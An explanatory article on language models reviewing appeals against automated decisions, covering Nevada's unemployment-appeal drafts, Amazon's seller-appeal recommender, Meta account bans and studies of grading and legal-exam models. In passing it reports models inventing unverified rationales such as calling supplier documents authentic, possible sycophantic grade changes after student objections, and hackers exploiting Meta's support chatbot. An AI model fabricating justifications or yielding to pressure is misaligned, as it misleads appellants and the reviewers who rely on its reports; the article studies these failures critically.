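# Language models as adjudicators of appeals against automated decisions

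## What is an appeal against an automated decision, and what would a language model do in it?

An appeal is a request to look at a decision again and change it. Software now makes many of the decisions that people appeal against. For example, a platform's classifier bans an account, an agency's system refuses a benefit, or an automated marker grades an essay. The first decision is the original ruling, and the appellant is the person or business contesting it. Whoever hears the appeal can uphold the first decision or reverse it in the appellant's favour. Appellants often make their case in ordinary prose, so a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be used to review it. A reviewer model is a language model that reads an appeal and recommends or makes a ruling.

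Appeals exist because checking every decision twice costs too much. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes this argument about courts. Losing parties often know something about the error that the tribunal does not. Letting them start the appeal makes use of that knowledge and saves money, because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases. The reasoning also applies well to a platform that removes a million posts and cannot recheck them all.

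### One appeal from start to finish

In this invented case, Dana sells refurbished headphones on an online marketplace. One night a fraud detector, a statistical model that scores accounts on their recent activity, gives her account 0.93 out of 1. Her sales have tripled in a week, her payout bank account is new, and two buyers have complained of fakes. Any score above 0.9 triggers a suspension, so the marketplace removes her listings and freezes her balance without a human looking at the account. The next morning she gets a notice that gives one reason, suspected sale of inauthentic goods, and links to a form with a text box and room for attachments.

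Dana attaches a wholesaler's invoice for 400 pairs. She points out that the rule bans counterfeits, and that refurbished headphones sold as refurbished are not counterfeits. She explains that she changed banks after moving house and that a school bought headphones for its language lab. Finally, she writes that the shop is her only income and asks for a second chance.

A reviewer model receives the appeal together with the account's file. It finds that the quantities on the invoice fit the listings, but it cannot tell whether the wholesaler exists. It therefore recommends waiting to rule and asks for proof that the wholesaler is a registered business, which Dana sends. A staff member then calls the wholesaler, confirms the sale and reverses the suspension, nineteen days after it began. If the wholesaler had never heard of Dana, the same appeal would have deserved to fail.

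*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a real case in which a customer received food three months past its date from an Amazon seller. The case began with a complaint, which was true, rather than with a detector. The seller lost at first under a zero-tolerance policy on food safety. It then sent purchase orders and stock records, and later a third party's inspection of the warehouse. In a final review, Amazon checked directly with the supplier. By then the file had grown from 2 facts to 13, including that this was one defect in 4,523 transactions. Amazon reinstated the seller after 107 days. The expired food still counted against the seller, but it proved less about the seller's business once the other facts were in the file.

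### What appellants write

Dana's text holds four different things, and each asks something different of whoever reads it.

The invoice is a new fact, and its value depends on whether it is genuine, which careful reading alone cannot establish. New facts also make it harder to learn from appeals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats a review on new evidence as a new decision. On that view, Dana's reversal does not show that the detector misjudged the data it had.

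Her point about refurbished goods is an argument about the rule. The text may be enough to settle it, because the reviewer needs only the rule, the listing and a sensible reading of both. Appellants also challenge the rules themselves. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) studied how people write appeals against content moderation, and found objections to the particular decision, the goal of moderating content, the idea of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer with power over only one account can do little about an objection to automation itself.

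The move and the school order are an account of circumstances, because they explain why innocent activity looked suspicious. The last paragraph is a plea, and it gives no reason to think that Dana sold genuine headphones.

Whether circumstances and pleas should count depends on what the appeal is for. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with volunteer Reddit moderators about appeals from users they had banned. The moderators were more willing to readmit users who apologised or made an effort to explain what had led to their behaviour, and they also tested whether users now understood the community's rules. That makes sense when the decision depends on how someone will behave in future. A fraud case is about what someone did, so an apology from Dana would be useless or would look like a confession. A reviewer model therefore needs instructions about which of these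 things may affect its decision, and a request to judge whether an appeal is convincing does not include them.

### Why appeals are harder than first decisions

A fraud detector assesses every account, and most are easy to judge, but an appeals desk reviews only the decisions that somebody chose to contest. *User Appeals*, an undated guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) for people who enforce platforms' rules, says that users tend to appeal decisions they care about and think are mistaken, because blatant offenders seldom bother. We can therefore infer little about a model's accuracy on appeals from its accuracy on all first decisions.

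The design of the appeal form also affects which appeals reach a reviewer. Atreja and colleagues ran a four-month experiment in a Reddit community of more than 29 million members, randomly assigning banned users to the ordinary appeal process or to one with extra questions about their behaviour and the rules. About 70% of the users who faced the questions gave up, yet moderators granted roughly as many appeals in that group as in the other, so the success rate among the appeals they saw roughly tripled. The similar totals suggest that the questions mostly deterred people whose appeals would have failed, but they don't prove it. The extra answers may have helped some appeals succeed while the effort put off other people with good ones.

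Selection also limits what the results of appeals can reveal about first decisions. Most people who suffer a mistake may never complain, so counting successful appeals is a poor way to estimate how many mistakes there are. Agarwal and colleagues show that the count still works as a minimum. If $R$ is the number of reversals and $\varepsilon$ the share of them that were not genuine admissions of error (goodwill, say, or new evidence), then the number of wrong removals $F$ satisfies

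$$F \geq (1-\varepsilon)R.$$

In their example, a platform removes a million items, promises an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of those reversals did not correct genuine errors. The number of genuine errors reversed on appeal is still a valid minimum when some people don't appeal, because any wrongful removals they leave unchallenged only add to the total.

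An appeal can also depend on facts that are not in the file. In the Amazon study, Du and colleagues looked at sellers' appeals that one human reviewer had rejected and a second re-examined. Second reviewers often changed the result because they had done more checking, for instance in supplier databases or transaction logs, and not because they had reasoned better about the same file. In 27 test cases, those that ended in reinstatement involved 4.89 checks on average, compared with 2.00 in the rest. A model that gets only the first reviewer's file lacks the information that decided the case. Du and colleagues warn that language models in this position tend to invent a plausible rationale, such as that the supplier's documents appear authentic, when they had no way to verify them.

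Finally, the text comes from someone who wants to win, and TSPA notes that open text fields can carry false or misleading information. But if the model ignored the text, it would be running the first decision again rather than hearing an appeal. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe this tension in legal decisions. The right to be heard requires a decision-maker whom the parties can persuade, yet the outcome should not depend on who has the more skilful advocate. Their setting has an advocate on each side, whereas in Dana's appeal only she makes an argument. She writes several paragraphs, the case against her is a score and two complaints, and nobody replies on the marketplace's behalf.

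### What the model does, and what it reads

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decision-making and found 17 recurring roles, including giving a second opinion and applying a fixed list of criteria. Four roles account for most of what a language model would do in an appeal.

A model can sort appeals, for example by putting Dana's in the queue for frozen balances or flagging a missing attachment. It can summarise the file or draft a reply. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes chat agents that collect a user's context or rebuttal and summarise it for a human reviewer. A model can also recommend a ruling, which a person then accepts or rejects; Amazon has deployed a system of this kind in its live seller appeals. Finally, a model can decide the appeal, with the ruling taking effect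 before any person has looked at it. TSPA reports that platforms often limit automation in appeals to setting priorities, making the decisions that affect users least and turning away people who have abused the process. TSPA says this is because appeals are the safety net for errors made elsewhere.

The four roles overlap. A sorter that sends Dana's appeal to a queue nobody reaches has in effect decided it. A summarizer that omits the invoice comes close to deciding it too, because the human reviewer may never open the attachment. A system's assigned role is therefore a weak guide to its power, and it helps to ask what a person would have to do to reach a different result.

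Every role depends on what the model receives. A minimal design gives it little beyond the material used for the first decision. TSPA points out that this keeps the two stages consistent but makes mistakes caused by the original process more likely to recur. Fuller designs add the appellant's text, the account's history and any policy changes since the first decision. The Amazon system receives details of the seller and the violation, the evidence, and the first reviewer's decision and reasoning. It also retrieves 20 past cases and keeps the 5 closest. A separate model that can read images first turns invoices, chat screenshots and photographs into structured text, and the model that weighs the case works from that text.

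Amazon's human reviewers settled some cases by querying internal tools or having someone look in a physical inventory bin, and the model could do neither. Du and colleagues therefore let it request more information as well as approve or reject. The system compares the case with earlier ones to work out which checks a ruling would need. The model requests evidence if the file has none for a critical check, but it may still approve if only a supporting check is missing. The invented case of Dana follows this pattern.

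### LLM-as-judge

Much of the research relevant to reviewer models is on LLM-as-judge, the use of a large language model (LLM) to score or choose between texts, answers or arguments. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the evaluation of objects, actions or decisions against set rules, criteria or preferences, which is broad enough to include appeals. In the survey's notation, $E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$, the model $P_{LLM}$ generates an evaluation $E$ from the thing under evaluation, $x$, joined to a context $C$. For Dana, $x$ is her appeal and file, and $C$ contains the marketplace's rule and the instruction to uphold or reverse. The evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two candidates or a pick from a longer list. The method spread as a cheap replacement for human raters of AI output, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026)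 traces it from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, 2023 frameworks for comparing chatbots' answers in pairs, to later work on translation and creative writing. An appeal looks more like a yes-or-no question about a single case, and the format matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 29 tasks, with 50 head-to-head trials and 50 single-answer trials per question. The models often picked a winner between two answers even when their own average scores showed little difference in quality. Success at choosing the better of two texts is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model would rule on a single appeal.

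### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful upholding means upholding a first decision that should have been reversed, as when Dana is honest but stays suspended. Wrongful reversal means reversing a first decision that was right, as when Dana sells fakes but gets her shop back. Wrongful upholding harms the appellant, while wrongful reversal mostly harms other people, in this case her next buyers.

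Suppose 1,000 appeals come in and 300 of them deserve reversal. The model reverses 85% of those 300 and upholds 95% of the other 700. These figures are invented.

| | Model reverses | Model upholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves reversal | 255 | 45 (wrongful upholdings) | 300 |
| Does not deserve reversal | 35 (wrongful reversals) | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 255 + 665 = 920 cases, or 92%. This is less impressive given that a reviewer that upheld every decision without reading the appeals would be right in 700 cases, or 70%, while failing all 300 people whom the appeal process exists to help. Because a single accuracy figure doesn't show such failures, a useful evaluation reports wrongly upheld and wrongly overturned decisions separately.

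The results depend as much on the mix of cases as on the model. If the model's two rates stay the same but only 100 of the 1,000 appeals deserve reversal, its accuracy rises to 94%, but it makes 45 wrongful reversals and 85 correct ones. More than a third of the appellants it reinstates should then have lost, compared with 12% before. Real mixes vary at least this much. In the Amazon study, human reviewers reinstated 19 of the 27 sellers in the test set but only 48 of 136 in the first weeks of live use. A system that upheld every original decision would have matched the reviewers in about 30% of the test cases and 65% of the live ones.

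The invented example also assumes that somebody knows which 300 appeals deserve to succeed. Real studies usually have only a human reviewer's rulings for comparison, and they report an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the model and the human ruled the same way. Agarwal and colleagues describe a reversal as the platform's own concession rather than an independent standard of truth, because the second review shares the platform's policy, training and tools. If the human reviewers wrongly turned down 45 honest sellers, turning down the same 45 would not lower a model's agreement rate.

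## Where are language models already used on appeals?

In August 2024 Nevada approved a contract with Google for a reviewer model that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The contract required the model to produce decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. Officials, lawyers and legislators have argued about the system in public ever since, so its design is fairly clear, but its results are not. Social media companies handle many more appeals and have disclosed much less about who or what reads them.

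### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's project began with a backlog of unemployment appeals. When the pandemic shut down the state's hospitality trade, benefit claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, May 2025). More than 40,000 appeals piled up at the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), the state agency that hears them. In September 2024, DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told Gizmodo that fewer than 5,000 were left (*Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*). The state had approved Google's contract only the month before, so referees had evidently cleared most of the backlog without the tool.

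In Nevada, an unemployment appeal starts with a hearing by video call, where all sides give evidence to a referee, a state employee who acts as the judge. Software transcribes the hearing, and a language model receives the transcript and the case documents. The system also searches a database of Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals and gives the model the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then drafts a ruling that would approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee checks the draft and the laws it cites, and signs it if it is right. If the referee disagrees, they rewrite it, and the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) investigates why the two differed. Nevada adapts an existing model through Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, rather than training a new one.

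So the model makes a recommendation to the referee, who decides the appeal. But a full draft has more influence than a bare "uphold" or "reverse" would, because the model also writes the reasons the claimant will read.

It is unclear from public descriptions of Nevada's project whether a person or a program denied the original claims. The project is therefore good evidence about how an agency might use a reviewer model, but weaker evidence about appeals against automated decisions.

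Unlike an online appeal such as Dana's, a Nevada appeal includes a hearing. Carl Stanfield, DETR's head of information technology, told Route Fifty that referees know what to look for in a draft because they took part in the hearing. This is a safeguard, since a referee may remember testimony that the draft leaves out, while the model has only the transcript. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), DETR's entry for a state technology award, lists judging witnesses' credibility among the tasks the tool leaves to referees. Yet if a worker and an employer give conflicting accounts of a dismissal, the draft ruling has to favour one of them, and the referee starts from that draft.

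### What 90% would mean

In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). Sewell said that teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". In 2024, Gizmodo reported that the contract cost $1 million. The total price is now $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that by March.

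DETR tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell says the agency has fixed both problems. The second is harder for a referee to catch. Anyone can look up a cited statute, but to notice that a draft leaves out a document's information, the referee has to remember the document or go back through the file, which is work the tool is supposed to save.

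If a tool just met the 90% target, state workers would disagree with about 500 of every 5,000 rulings it drafted. The target also doesn't distinguish between decisions wrongly upheld and decisions wrongly reversed, so a tool could meet it while making nearly all its mistakes against claimants. DETR wants the actual agreement rate to be somewhat higher than 90%, but the public accounts don't include a measured rate.

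Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, proposed a different standard, telling Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only if they are at least as good as a human. Meeting Nevada's target wouldn't show that, because the target measures only agreement with state workers, not how often two referees would disagree about the same case.

Critics have also cited error rates from tests of other systems. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a legal commentary on the Nevada project, cites research in which models gave incorrect or misleading answers between 17% and 33% of the time, and presents this as a problem with Google's model. According to Gizmodo, however, the researchers tested commercial products for legal research. Those products also retrieve laws and court opinions, so the result is a fair warning about the technique, but it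 isn't an estimate of how often Nevada's drafts are wrong.

### How much time the tool saves

DETR has promised from the start that the tool would save a lot of time. In mid-2024 Stanfield said that writing up an appeal took three hours on average and that the AI could produce a ruling within five minutes (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). A year later he told Route Fifty that the model needed two minutes and the referee another three to five. By March 2026 the agency was allowing 10 to 30 minutes for human review, in addition to five minutes for the tool.

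On the latest figures, a three-hour appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes with AI. But the agency says that some appeals take only 10 minutes without it, and those would become slower. The total time saved depends on how many appeals are long, and since the average is three hours, a good number probably are.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, argued to Gizmodo that the model saves time only if the review is cursory. Even the longer reviews take half an hour, much less than three hours, which partly answers her argument. But her concern is still reasonable for the most complex cases. Stanfield says a hearing can last up to five hours, and nobody can reread that much testimony in 30 minutes, so the referee would be relying on memory and on the model's account of what witnesses said.

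If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, a court may have to leave it in place. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. Matthew Dahl, who worked on the legal research study, said it may also be hard to tell afterwards whether an error came from the model or from the person who edited its draft.

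Legislators have other objections. Claimants don't have to consent before their appeal goes through the tool, and State Senator Dina Neal says the state is contracting away their rights without their knowledge. She sponsored a failed bill on AI oversight in 2025 and plans to bring it back in 2027. Her colleague Skip Daly doubts the savings and expects staff to grow too comfortable with the tool. DETR's answer to most of these worries is that a referee signs off on the decision, but whether such sign-off works is a separate question.

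### Is Nevada using it yet?

Public accounts conflict on when the system came into use. Route Fifty described it in May 2025 as already in use and quoted the state's estimate that it had made the process four times faster. In an award entry from the same year, DETR made the equivalent claim that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75%. It also said that consistency had "significantly improved", but gave no figures for this. In March 2026, however, The Nevada Independent reported that DETR planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". The earlier claims may have described trials, but either way they are poor evidence of what happens to real claimants.

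Later that spring, Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, wrote in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece for The Nevada Independent, that DETR had launched the tool and that claimants could not opt out. He may be right about the launch, but an opinion piece is weak evidence for it. As of late 2026, it is unclear how many appeals, if any, the tool has helped decide.

### Meta's account bans

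Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made two relevant statements about AI, without explaining in either exactly what happens to an appeal. In January 2025 it said it was using large language models "to provide a second opinion on some content" (quoted in Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). The quoted words don't mention appeals. The second opinion could be a check on a classifier before the first decision, when no user would have complained yet.

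The second statement came in March 2026, when Meta announced that it would rely more on AI both to decide whether accounts had violated its policies and to handle appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). By July the company had cut thousands of jobs, including those of employees who had done this work. The announcement connects AI to appeals, but "AI" could mean a language model that reads the user's explanation, a classifier that scores the account again, or both. It is also unclear how often a person confirms the result.

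Constantin's article summarises a New York Times investigation into users who lost their accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened.

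Those cases show that appeals failed and that there was no obvious way to reach a person. They are weaker evidence about whether a person or a program made the decisions. Constantin describes Hanson's rejection as automated, but either could have sent the parts of Meta's reply that she quotes. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The petition shows that the complaint is widespread, but it doesn't establish what Meta's systems do.

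Meta disputes that AI has made things worse. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said its latest tools find 10% more violations than human moderators do, with 13% fewer errors. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those bans are weak evidence about the new tools, but the use of older tools doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

The 13% figure is hard to use without knowing the human staff's error rate. If staff made 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, the new tools would make 87, and if staff made 10, the tools would make about 9. The claim also concerns moderation in general, and accuracy there is a poor guide to accuracy on appeals.

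Meta's AI assistants do not necessarily decide anything when they answer users' questions, but they could still be useful. Bernard reports research by Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School and his collaborators in which people played users whose posts a platform had removed. The participants thought less of language models than of humans as moderators, but models that explained the decision and the rules could build trust. An assistant with access to accounts also brings risks. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A hijacked account can end in a ban, as Rodney's did, so a badly secured assistant could lead to bans that users then have to appeal.

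In August 2025, TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems. Bernard's account of the plan covers moderation as a whole, so it doesn't establish whether TikTok now uses language models to review appeals.

### The Oversight Board's criticism

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, took its first case about a permanent account ban in 2026. The ruling, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), came out on June 4 and upheld the ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

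Internal experts at Meta made the decision in this case after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and Meta, not the account holder, referred it to the Board. The case was therefore not an appeal against an automated decision, but it is relevant because of the public comments the Board received. More than 750 met the Board's terms for submission, and most came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that their bans appeared automatic, with no human oversight even on appeal.

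The Board reported these comments as users' accounts and did not investigate each one. MediaPost, in *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, reported a finding that Meta fails to give banned users "meaningful assistance", but in the ruling that phrase describes what some commenters wrote. The Board's own conclusions were narrower. It found that Meta's rules on bans were unclear and sometimes contradictory, and that the company lacked a clear framework for deciding when a safety threat justifies a permanent ban. A reviewer model would face both problems, since it can't apply a rule consistently if Meta publishes conflicting versions of it. On one Meta page, a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, while on another it may follow ten.

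Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations. Under these principles, platforms should tell users what part automation played, let them give written reasons for an appeal and prioritise human review in edge cases. Most of what a language model could add depends on those written reasons, because without them it has no argument from the user to read. The principles do not specify whether a person or a model would identify the edge cases.

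Meta welcomed the decision and said it would respond after reviewing the Board's proposals. For now, the Board has no authority to hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

### Independent appeals in Europe

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, also lets EU users take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts, although the body's decisions do not bind the platform. One such body, the Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content.

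An overturn rate this high can occur even when a platform gets few of its decisions wrong, because users choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform makes a million decisions and 20,000 of them are mistakes, an error rate of 2%. If 370 people with good complaints and 130 with bad ones reach the Centre, it will overturn 74% of the decisions it reviews.

Platforms also affect which cases Appeals Centre Europe can review, because the Centre needs them to supply content that is no longer public. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content during the year and received two. The cases it can review are therefore probably weighted towards content that is still online, such as a scam that a user reported and the platform refused to remove. In those disputes, overturning the decision means the platform should have taken something down. These cases therefore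 provide little evidence about people who lost their own posts or accounts. Evidence on account suspensions is especially limited. For the year to March 2026, the Centre said that platforms failed to provide the necessary content in the vast majority of suspension cases, though it has since noted some improvement at Meta.

A default ruling goes to the user because the platform has not supplied the material, so it is not a judgement on the content. The 74% figure seems to exclude these rulings, since it covers only cases where the Centre could review the content. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025), a summary of the Centre's first report, gives an overturn rate of more than three-quarters without stating that restriction, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

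The rate also varies too much to be a good measure of the platforms' performance. It was 59% in the Centre's previous report, even though the two reporting periods overlap by six months. The mix of cases may explain part of the jump, because fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes from April 2026. The Centre also says it has little information on how often platforms carry out its decisions, so users who win can't be sure of getting anything.

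The table sets Nevada's and Meta's systems beside Amazon's live system for seller appeals.

| System | What the model does | Human sign-off | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada unemployment appeals | Drafts a ruling from the hearing record | A referee must sign | Contract target of 90%; no measured rate reported |
| Amazon seller appeals | Recommends reinstating, rejecting or asking for evidence | A person accepts or rejects the recommendation | Agreement with human reviewers |
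| Meta account appeals | AI handles appeals, but the type of model is unclear | Unclear | No figure for appeals; Meta claims 13% fewer moderation mistakes than staff |
| Meta second opinions | A language model gives a view on some content; use on appeals unclear | Unclear | No figure reported |
| Meta support assistants | Answer users' questions; no documented role in rulings | Not applicable to answers | No figure reported |

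## How often do language models decide appeals correctly?

The best result so far on real appeals comes from Amazon, where a model's recommendation matched the human reviewer's ruling in 132 of 136 live cases. Models have done much worse in most other settings, though many of those tests used older models or gave the model a different task. Almost none of the researchers had an independent record of which appeals deserved to succeed, so their results mostly measure agreement rather than correctness.

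### How Amazon's system reaches a recommendation

At Amazon, the first human reviewer of an appeal is called the Maker, and the second, more expert reviewer is called the Checker. Du and colleagues scored the system on whether it matched the Checker's ruling on appeals that a Maker had rejected. They don't say whether software or staff originally penalised the sellers.

The system represents each case as a chain of evidence, action, factor and decision. An invoice is evidence. An action is a check that somebody carries out, such as looking up the supplier in a business registry. The result supports a factor, such as "supplier relationship confirmed", and the factors support a decision on whether to reinstate the seller. The system extracts these chains from the written records of old cases. When a Checker overturned a Maker's decision, the system also stores a link between the factor the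 Maker relied on and the one that displaced it.

For a new appeal, the system looks up which checks settled similar cases that a Maker had rejected for the same reason. It asks for more information when the file has no evidence for a critical check, rather than when the model's confidence is low.

This makes it harder for the model to call a supplier authentic without citing evidence. A well-made forged invoice could still pass, because the system treats a check as verified when the file contains evidence that fully supports it.

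### The test on old cases

Du and colleagues ran every version on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They built the library from earlier cases and tested on later ones. They report only percentages, but the test set was small enough that the counts are easy to work out.

| Version | Agreement with Checkers | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of similar past cases, no model reasoning | 37.0% | 10 of 27 |
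| Model given past cases as plain text | 63.0% | 17 of 27 |
| The same, with the option to ask for evidence | 66.7% | 18 of 27 or 16 of 24 |
| Plain model | 70.8% | 17 of 24 |
| Plain model with the option to ask for evidence | 87.5% | 21 of 24 |
| Full system | 95.8% | 23 of 24 |

Checkers reinstated 19 of the 27 sellers, so a system that reinstated everybody would have scored 70.4%. The plain model scored only slightly higher, at 70.8%.

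Letting the model ask for evidence raised the score to 87.5%. Du and colleagues count a request as a match, even though the Checker did rule, if the Checker relied on an essential check that the file could not support. That is a reasonable way to score a system that shouldn't guess, but it means that neither 87.5% nor the full system's 95.8% is the share of appeals decided as the Checker decided them. They don't report how many matches were requests.

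The paper describes 27 cases, but some of its percentages fit only a total of 24 and others only 27, with no explanation. This affects its conclusion that giving the model past cases as plain text made it worse (63.0%, down from 70.8%). Those figures fit 17 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 24, so the apparent drop may come entirely from the different totals. If the full system's score leaves out three cases that it failed, the system matched the Checkers in 23 of 27, or 85%.

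Even taken at face value, agreement in 23 of 24 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate of roughly 80% to 99%. The full system was two cases ahead of the simpler version that had the option to ask.

### The live results

The system has run in Amazon's live appeals since January 17, 2026. The results table gives 132 matches in 136 cases, or 97.1%, while the abstract gives 96.3%, which would be 131 matches. The two figures differ by only one case, and both are far above the 65% that a system would have scored by upholding every rejection.

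The system recommended reinstating 47 sellers, and the Checkers reinstated all of them. That is too few cases to support Du and colleagues' claim that the system ensures no wrongful reinstatements occur. If about 6% of its recommendations to reinstate were wrong, it would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of making 47 without a mistake.

The published rates also imply that in three of the four mismatches, the system asked for more information and the Checker refused the appeal, while in the fourth, the system rejected a seller whom the Checker reinstated. Du and colleagues explain the mismatches as cases that Checkers resolved with internal tools, where the system correctly signalled that it could not rule. That explanation fits the three requests but not the fourth case, where the system did rule and, by the Checker's standard, wrongly upheld the rejection. That error affected only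 one of the 48 sellers the Checkers reinstated.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the Checkers saw the recommendation before ruling. Du and colleagues say only that the system worked "asynchronously" in the live workflow. This could mean that it ran alongside the Checkers without influencing them, or that its output reached them later in the queue but before they decided. If they read it first, some of the agreement may come from Checkers following the recommendation. Amazon could remove this doubt with little effort by hiding the output until the Checker has ruled.

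### How past rulings affect new ones

The full system also depends on the quality of earlier rulings. In the expired-food case, it retrieved nine similar cases, all of which had ended in reinstatement.

Yao (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how past cases influence a model that decides refund and claim requests. The model received a written policy, a request and three past cases. Yao kept the request fixed and changed either the past cases' recorded outcomes or their facts. The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, had approved on some of four tries and denied on the others.

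In one example, a player requested a refund for a game they had been banned from. The model approved the request in one of six runs without past cases, in none of six when the past cases were recorded as denied, and in all six when the same cases were recorded as approved. In a DeepSeek run on public policies, switching the recorded outcomes changed the approval rate by 43 percentage points. The change was only 9 points when the past cases closely copied a different request from the one being decided, which suggests that the relevance of the past cases affected the model's decisions.

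The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao hid the outcomes, two models approved less often after seeing strong facts than after seeing weak ones, perhaps because the new request looked weaker by comparison.

A reviewer should arguably follow precedent in a close case. But if Checkers have been too harsh on some type of seller for years, a model that learns from their rulings will be too harsh as well, and its agreement rate will still be high. Yao's requests were first decisions rather than appeals, and Amazon's structured chains may work differently from plain summaries. Switching the outcomes in Amazon's library and rerunning the close cases would be an easy way to find out.

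### When students appeal a model's grades

In Amazon's appeals, people had ruled at least once before the model did. Exam objections in a Turkish programming course are closer to appeals against automated decisions, because language models both graded the exams and ruled on the objections. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025) describe the system, which they used at Gebze Technical University in autumn 2024, in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*. A student who disagreed with a grade wrote an objection on a form, and the model received it along with the question, the marking scheme, the answer and the first evaluation.

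The models graded about 850 papers, and students appealed 185 times. The grade changed in 137 of those appeals (74%). The average grade across all 185 rose from 21.59 to 34.37 out of 100. The researchers report no human check of the appeal rulings, so it's unclear how many of the changes were right.

One explanation is that the first grades were often wrong and the appeals corrected them. This is plausible, since students complained of zeros for partly correct answers and of confusion between the programming languages C++ and Java. Another explanation is that the model changed grades merely because students objected, a tendency called sycophancy. It left 48 grades unchanged, so it didn't yield to every objection, but sycophancy could still explain many of the changes.

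Chance could also explain part of the rise. Graders are sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous, and students who got an unluckily low grade have more reason to appeal. Their grades would therefore rise on average even if someone re-marked the papers without reading the objections.

The study's other results suggest that chance could have played a large part. On the same 73 final exams, GPT-4o gave an average of 36.11 and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave 43.59, although they ranked the students similarly. That 7.5-point gap is as large as the average rise for students who appealed their final exam grades. Two human graders also differed, giving a sample of 30 papers averages of 6.80 and 9.00 on a question worth 15 points. So there is no obviously correct grade to compare the new ones with.

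Several experienced graders could mark the appealed papers without seeing the first grade or the objection. If their marks were close to the new grades, the appeals mostly corrected errors. The researchers could also rerun the model on the same papers without the objections. Any rise in grades that remained would come from the second marking, and the rest of the original rise would come from the objections.

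That would still not show whether the objections were good ones. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) uses a design that could help, with invented grade appeals in which fixed rules determine the right answer. Under one rule, a personal story without the required documents isn't enough for approval. The pleas vary in emotion and fluency, so if the ruling changes with the plea, the model has made a mistake.

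### A Polish exam for appeal judges

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, such as a complaint that an authority should have rejected a rival's bid. Public bodies, rather than software, make the original decisions. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the Chamber's 2025 qualifying exam under the time limits that human candidates faced.

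In the written part of the exam, each model had to draft a judgment on one case. A pass required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The jury gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, 8. All three got zero for their use of legal provisions, even though they could search a database of statutes, commentary and past rulings.

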